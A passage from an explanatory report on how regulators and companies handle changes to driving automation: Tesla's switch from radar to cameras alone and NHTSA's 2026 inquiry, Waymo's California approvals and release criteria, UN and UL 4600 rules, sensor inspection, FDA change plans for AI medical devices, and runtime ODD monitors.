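Wear could worsen the effect of these conditions. Low sun might blind a camera behind a pitted windscreen but not one behind new glass. The regulator's published documents don't describe the condition of the windscreens in the nine crashes, so nobody can tell from them whether wear contributed.

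The larger change to the sensors was deliberate: in mid-2021, Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced degradation detection as part of the change. New cars came without radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also turned off the radar in older cars by a software update. The phrase "without any code change" therefore does not apply here. The older cars kept the same hardware, but any earlier validation of cameras and radar together no longer applied to them.

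Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the change by writing that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). His point was that a poor sensor can make a good one's data worse. He also argued that cameras and neural networks should be enough because humans drive with their eyes and brains.

The argument about noise is valid but limited. Suppose a camera estimates an object's sideways position with a typical error of 0.2 m, and a radar with a typical error of 1 m. If their errors are independent, a plain average of the two has an error of about 0.5 m, which is worse than the camera alone. The best weighting puts 96% of the weight on the camera, but reduces the camera's error by only about 2%. A company that tested mostly in clear weather could reasonably conclude that radar wasn't worth using.

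If the camera's error grows to 4 m in fog and the radar's stays at 1 m, the best weighting relies mainly on the radar and has an error of just under 1 m. But if the software keeps its clear-weather weighting, the error is about 3.8 m. So radar helps only if the software can detect that the camera has become unreliable, or if the system brakes on the radar's evidence alone. The Tesla in Delray Beach didn't brake even though it had radar.

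People drive by sight, but a sensible driver who can't see the road slows down, and FSD can do the same only if it recognises poor visibility. This weakens Tesla's comparison of its cameras with human eyes. Musk may have accepted part of the case for radar. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a second-hand Chinese account of reporting by Electrek, says he privately acknowledged that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. It also says he had overruled engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

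According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a newer technique, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of performance from glare. The name suggests that the software uses the camera's raw measurements of light, which may keep detail that ordinary image processing loses in very bright areas. That could help with glare, but it is unlikely to help as much with thick dust or fog, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

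### What the case implies for sensor drift

A car with a worn camera, like a car in fog, has to detect that its sensing has become inadequate, and it may have only the impaired sensor to do this with. Fog is easier to detect in one way, because it often arrives within minutes and software can compare the current image with a clear one from the same trip. A windscreen that has become hazy over five years provides no such contrast. But fog gives the system only seconds to respond, while software can look for wear in weeks of data and a workshop can inspect the car. The failures in the nine crashes therefore don't prove that Tesla's cars would miss gradual wear. Together with the track tests, in which one car took about 15 minutes to report a blocked radar, they are evidence that drivers shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as proof that the sensors are working.

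### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. It asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It also asked for the results of any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla removed radar. Those results would be the most direct evidence of whether removing radar made the system worse.

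Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the company had already submitted. The regulator wants the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it, and says the document appears particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and although the title sounds damaging, it isn't enough to establish what Tesla's engineers had found.

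The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla said it can drive in a whiteout. Such statements can widen the conditions in which the system is used without any change to the car, because an owner who believes them is less likely to take over when fog appears. They are also hard to reconcile with a function meant to warn that visibility has become too poor.

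Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026, and it faced fines of up to $27,874 a day if it failed to respond properly. The public may not see much of the answer, since Tesla can ask for confidential treatment. In October 2026, Digital Trends described the engineering analysis as still under way and reported no recall from it.

### Missing rates and successful warnings

Crash investigations can show how a failure happened, but not how often it happens. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is about one per 356,000, but this ratio is a poor measure of how often the system fails because the total includes cars whose owners may never use FSD. The crash count is also probably too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes.

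The cases also include only failures. If degradation detection warned a driver in time and the driver slowed down, or if the driver noticed the fog without a warning, there was no crash to investigate. None of the nine crashes came to the regulator through an owner's complaint, so its file contains hardly any information about near misses. Without records of successful warnings, nobody can calculate what share of dangerous conditions the system detects.

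Tesla's large fleet mileage also provides little evidence about how safely FSD drives in fog if few of those miles were in fog. By the rule of three, the same is true of any rare condition. Yet one of the statements in NHTSA's letter says that FSD can react safely to any scenario, however rare, because the fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes.

In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report crashes and the miles driven with these systems switched on. Nine years later, in an information request to Tesla, NHTSA still had to ask for monthly mileage with FSD, with Autopilot and with neither. Those figures could be used to calculate an overall crash rate for each, but not a rate for fog or glare, because NHTSA didn't ask Tesla to break down the miles by visibility.

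## What approval and monitoring rules require after a change

Approval rules mostly apply to changes a company decides to make. A company usually has to ask a regulator before it opens a new city or introduces a new vehicle, but no one has to file anything when a camera slowly turns on its bracket. Software updates fall between these two cases.

### California's approval of Waymo's expansion

In California, the DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides in them. A manufacturer must describe the cars' operational design domain (ODD) to the DMV and file an amended application before making certain changes. These include any expansion of the area where the cars may drive, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The DMV grants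 a permit if it has the required information and is satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk.

On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved Waymo to operate in more of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego, and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then needed the commission's approval, because a company must submit a new passenger safety plan before any change that would "materially affect the approaches" in the old one. Waymo filed the new plan in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) on 28 January, and the commission approved it on 14 August.

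The table shows the ODD that the DMV approved, from Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*.

| Part of the ODD | What the approval covers | New since March 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California | Yes, larger |
| Vehicle | Jaguar I-PACE and Ojai | Yes, Ojai added |
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways | No |
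| Speed | All speed limits | No |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road | No |
| Time | Day and night | No |

These descriptions are so broad that Waymo could greatly change its service without updating them. The DMV had approved freeways by March 2025, about eight months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. The fleet's freeway mileage could then grow a hundredfold without a new entry in the ODD. The statement doesn't mention roadworks, flood water or dark traffic lights, so on Shakeri's permissive reading the ODD always included them.

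The statement also has no entry for sensors. The Ojai carries the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, which uses different sensors from the Jaguar's, yet the same descriptions apply to both. The DMV had to authorise the Ojai as a new vehicle, but a Jaguar whose sensors have aged three years since its approval still counts as the same vehicle.

Within the ODD, Waymo may restrict or adjust where and when its cars drive, for example in certain weather or around certain road features. This lets it act within hours, as it did after the flood in San Antonio. Waymo may also lift its own restrictions, and after the roadworks incidents in spring 2026 it decided for itself when to resume freeway driving. Since the ban in November, it has had to convince the DMV first.

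Companies can also release software between approvals. The commission's history of Waymo's expansions lists DMV approvals in March and November 2025, but in August Waymo released the software behind the school-bus fault.

The commission's decision came almost nine months after the DMV's, compared with 50 days for the Los Angeles expansion in 2024 and 63 days for San José in 2025. The commission's staff asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about its procedures during major disruptions, and spent little of the extra time on how the cars drive.

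San Diego's public transport agency protested that stalled Waymos could block streets and trolley tracks, and cited San Francisco's power cut as an example. The commission's staff rejected the protest because the DMV regulates safe operation on public roads, although the commission did consider how Waymo would protect passengers and the public in a similar disruption. But the DMV had approved the expansion a month before the power cut, so its review could not have considered this evidence. The DMV can still restrict a permit later, as it did with freeways.

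### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo does much of the detailed checking itself. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a particular combination of software and hardware is ready for a particular deployment.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks | Depends on place or vehicle | Covers hardware |
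|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Possible attacks and their consequences | Not stated | Yes |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests | Yes | Yes |
| Collision avoidance | Response to conflicts that other road users start | Yes | No |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates against a human benchmark | Yes | No |
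| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Yes | No |
| Road rules | Compliance with the traffic rules that apply | Yes | No |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Yes | No |
| High severity | Scenarios with a high potential for injury | Yes | No |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug | Yes | Yes |
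| Risk management | Risks from missing or poorly covered requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Field safety | New problems in the operating fleet | Not stated | Yes |

Favarò and colleagues define the context of a release as the vehicle and its use, the ODD, and the deployment's locations and size. They mention context in eight of the criteria. Traffic laws also differ by location.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo assembles a set of collision avoidance scenarios for each operational design domain (ODD). Waymo runs the new software through them in simulation and counts collisions and serious injuries. Its report also explains how the ODD differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new. This is a sensible way to reuse old tests, but how well they cover a new kind of road depends on which scenarios someone thought to add for it.

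Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* that it applies the same analysis before it makes safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicles. These triggers cover more than changes to the ODD statement. Expanding onto freeways also triggers a parallel review of whether the company's operations and incident teams are ready, and a new set of sensors may trigger a special review.

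None of the twelve criteria mentions ageing sensors. A worn camera could come up as a malfunction under system safety, or through field monitoring if it caused a noticeable problem. Waymo's criteria also cover maintenance, but Favarò and colleagues don't say how often to test an old sensor.

An approval can come with conditions. Waymo can leave dense fog out of the ODD, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where it is less sure of the car's performance. For example, if engineers think a release could cause at most one injury crash per 100,000 miles in fog, a cap of 10,000 foggy miles would limit the expected number of injury crashes to 0.1. The cap limits the damage if the release is worse than Waymo predicted, though it doesn't make the car safer per mile.

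The experts responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board approves both the targets and the release. It weighs the twelve results together, and no criterion formally outranks the others. However, Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked or restricted deployments. A separate team assembles the safety case, the structured argument that the whole process works.

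Waymo judges its own evidence and doesn't publish the targets. Its engineers know the system better than any regulator, and the company could lose its permits after a serious crash, so it has good reason to be careful. But an outsider can't tell whether the freeway software passed comfortably, or whether good results elsewhere outweighed a weak one on roadworks. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company checks after release whether the cars are meeting the metrics that the approval relied on, but without the targets, outsiders can't tell when the cars fall short.

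### UN rules for higher speeds and automated driving

UN Regulation 157 shows how an expansion can require specific new proof. The 2020 version limited automated lane-keeping to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. The required detection range is 46 m at 60 km/h and 150 m at 130 km/h, so it increases by a factor of 3.3 while the speed increases by a factor of 2.2.

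The regulation therefore links the domain to the sensor numerically, which California's ODD statement doesn't do. It also uses type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. A manufacturer that modifies an approved model must notify the authority, which decides whether new evidence is needed.

Regulation 157 is less exact about how safe the system must be. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares it with the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. Both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU rules tie the risk criteria to the system's own operational design domain. Without that tie, a motorway system could match human drivers' average safety over all roads and still be less safe than they are on motorways.

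A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was close to taking effect in late 2026. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum had adopted the text on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but countries could still object. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the draft, provisionally numbered 185, counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries disagree, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

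The new regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) says manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road. Under a parallel UN text intended for countries such as the United States, manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use them to refine their list of hazards, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

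Occurrence reporting should help with domain expansion, because a new kind of failure can lead to a report even if nobody changed the ODD. It will probably work less well for slow drift. Suppose a fleet has 100 reportable occurrences a year, five of them involving cars with old sensors. If wear doubles the rate in those cars, the total rises to 105, well within the normal variation of about 10 either way. An authority that counted those cars separately would see 10 occurrences instead of five, and a count of at least 10 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. So the reports need to include the age of the sensors.

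Some details are still open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists the description of ODDs, in-service monitoring and system updates among the working group's future topics. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed measurable criteria for classifying occurrences, as well as an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. San Francisco's power cut illustrates why a fleet needs such a plan.

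The United States is further from binding rules on these points. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on possible guidance about safety cases, monitoring and roadworks, among other topics. The comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### A threshold that reopens the safety case

Developers who follow UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold. Crossing the threshold means the claim may no longer be true, which gives developers a way to notice drift before a crash.

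Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that a car on a freeway detects stopped vehicles at least 100 m away when nothing blocks its view. The developer could count how often cars detect a stopped vehicle later than that, and set a limit of one late detection per 1,000 stopped vehicles. If the fleet passes 10,000 stopped vehicles in a month and detects 25 of them late, the rate is over the limit and the claim has failed, even if every car stopped in time. The developer must then reopen the safety case. It might clean or replace sensors, lower the cars' top speed, or find evidence that a shorter detection range is safe.

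This indicator would respond to worn radars, hazy windscreens and new kinds of stopped vehicle. It wouldn't show which of these was the cause, so engineers would need to compare old cars with new ones and familiar roads with new ones. The indicator also leaves out any stopped vehicle that the car never detects.

The developer chooses the indicators and thresholds, so a weak choice, such as counting only crashes, can make a safety case look sound for years. UL 4600 is most useful when the indicators measure something that changes well before anyone is hurt.

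### Inspecting sensors in private cars

Robotaxis return to a depot where staff can check them, but a private car may go for years without anyone testing its camera. Periodic inspection is the obvious way to find slow wear. The EU's minimum inspection rules, which date from 2014, cover brakes, steering, lights and some electronic systems, such as airbags and stability control, but they don't require a test of whether a car's camera and radar can still detect an obstacle. In the United States, each state decides whether to require inspection, and many don't.

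In April 2025, the European Commission proposed updating EU vehicle inspection rules to cover driver-assistance systems and requiring annual inspections for cars and vans over ten years old. The annual inspections would include many of the cars most likely to have worn sensors.

How much an annual inspection would achieve depends on the test. The cheapest test reads the car's stored faults, but it finds only those the car has already detected, so a car that never detects its worn camera would pass every year. A better test would place a target at a known position and compare that with the position the car reports. This could find a misaligned camera directly, much as a workshop does when it recalibrates one, but it requires space, equipment and the manufacturer's cooperation.

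Even if an annual test caught every fault, faults that begin at random times through the year would last six months on average before an inspector found them. A workshop that replaces a windscreen could check the camera the same day, so testing after relevant repairs might do more good than more frequent general inspections.

### Drift in AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also focuses mainly on changes that a manufacturer makes. A manufacturer generally needs a new clearance if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Getting a new clearance each time would be slow for an AI that needs regular adjustment, so since 2022, US law has let manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. To do this, a manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer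 will test them and their possible effects. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

A supplier of breast-screening AI could use such a plan to set a new threshold after each upgrade of the X-ray machines. The plan might specify how many cancers the supplier's sample must include and how many the AI may miss at the new threshold. In Scotland, a rule like this would have made the supplier collect more cases before it set the second threshold.

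The plan covers changes to the AI, but the Scottish problem began with a change to another company's machine. In the United States, manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a rise in the share of women flagged might not count as any of these, and someone would have to be monitoring that share to notice it. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect drift, but the request created no new duties.

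### Monitoring the ODD while driving

A regulator can't follow every car, but software in the car can check whether the car is still within its operational design domain. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which a monitor detects that the car is approaching a limit and reduces the car's functions before its performance becomes unsafe. In thickening fog, for instance, a car might slow down first and pull over only if the fog got worse.

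In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe a monitor they built for a car that parks itself. They started with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and worked back to conditions that could cause it, such as darkness, rain or fog. They gave each condition measurable limits. The thickest class of fog, for example, means visibility below 60 m. While the car drives, the monitor measures these conditions and enters them in a Bayesian network, which combines them with the uncertainty of the data and the neural network. The Bayesian network then estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is.

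They also used simulated drives to learn more exact limits. At high speed in heavy rain, the learned rule places fog values up to 2,615 inside the ODD and higher values outside it. This looks odd because elsewhere in the paper fog is measured by visibility in metres, so a higher value means clearer air. The simulation may have used a different scale, or the rule may reflect a quirk of the simulated drives. Either way, someone needs to check learned limits before a car relies on them.

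Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the whole ODD from recorded data because experts often can't list every condition or how the conditions affect one another. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped curve that is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. The score for a new condition *x* combines all the curves:

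α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*))(1 − α₂(*x*)) … (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*))

The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose the only recorded conditions are visibilities of 200 m and 300 m, each curve has a width of 50 m, and the threshold is 0.5. A visibility of 250 m scores 0.61 on each curve and 0.85 combined, so it is inside. A visibility of 450 m scores 0.01 and is outside, even though clearer air is probably easier to drive in. If engineers know that a condition doesn't belong in the ODD, the method narrows the nearby curves until that condition's score falls below the threshold.

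Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and an aviation case. The method always gives the same result for the same data, which is useful to a certifier. But the shape of the ODD doesn't depend on how often the system met each condition, so a condition recorded once counts as much as one recorded 10,000 times. By the rule of three, 10,000 records provide much more evidence about safety than one. Christensen and colleagues keep the counts separately, and an assessor would need to check those too.

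They also see the ability to update such an ODD with new data as an advantage. Updating it is safe only if someone decides which new data belong in it. If every road the fleet had driven on automatically became part of the ODD, the fleet could expand its own domain just by driving on new roads.

All these monitors detect only what their designers chose to measure. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's conditions include light, rain, speed and the state of the road surface, but not the camera's angle or scratches on its lens. A car with a turned camera would therefore get the same values for all the listed conditions as a car with a correctly aimed camera on the same road. The data-derived ODD has the same gap unless someone adds a measure of sensor health as a dimension.

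Data can also fall within a written ODD and still be unfamiliar to the system's neural network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits engineers set for a whole system don't always match the limits of the data its neural network learned from. For example, a specification may allow rain at night, while the training images contain hardly any wet streets with bright reflections.

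One way to reduce the problem is to look for anything unfamiliar without naming it in advance. Gadd's *Handling change during operation* describes a network trained on street scenes with unrelated pieces of other images pasted in, so that it learns to mark parts of a scene it doesn't recognise. Gadd argues that detecting a change is very useful even if the system can't deal with it. This method could help detect a new kind of vehicle or a badly pitted windscreen, but it would probably miss a slightly turned camera, which needs a direct alignment check.

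### Whether every change should need approval

Monitoring can miss a lot, which is a reason to make companies get approval for every change. The main objection is that this would delay improvements as well as mistakes. Waymo's fleet drives about 100 million miles in six months and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or roughly 18 in 50 days. If an update would prevent a tenth of these, delaying it for a 50-day review would result in almost two additional injury crashes.

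Harmful updates cause crashes too. Suppose that nine out of ten updates each prevent a tenth of injury crashes, the other adds a tenth, and without a review the bad update would stay in use for 100 days. Delaying each of the nine good updates by 50 days would allow about 17 injury crashes that they would have prevented, while stopping the bad one would prevent about four. Under these assumptions, reviewing every update leads to more injury crashes than reviewing none.

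The best argument for reviewing updates before release is that a bad update may do much more harm than a typical good one does good. That harm may also fall mainly on a small group, such as freeway road workers or, after the school-bus release, children. A review need not take 50 days or cover every update. A company could restrict its cars or fix a known fault immediately and report it afterwards, but get approval before adding a new kind of road or a new set of sensors.

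Delaying an expansion can also lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. Many of Waymo's supporters, who included Mothers Against Drunk Driving and two cycling groups, made a version of this argument to the CPUC, citing fewer collisions and less impaired driving. The argument is strong for expanding to more city streets like those where Waymo already has a long record, but weaker for a new kind of road, because the review is supposed to test whether the cars are safer there.

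None of these options would catch sensor wear, because it happens without anyone submitting a change for approval. A regulator could instead give approvals an expiry date. To renew an approval, the manufacturer would have to show how its oldest sensors perform in the conditions where its cars now drive. This would not delay updates, and the burden would fall mainly on manufacturers that had not kept track of their older cars.
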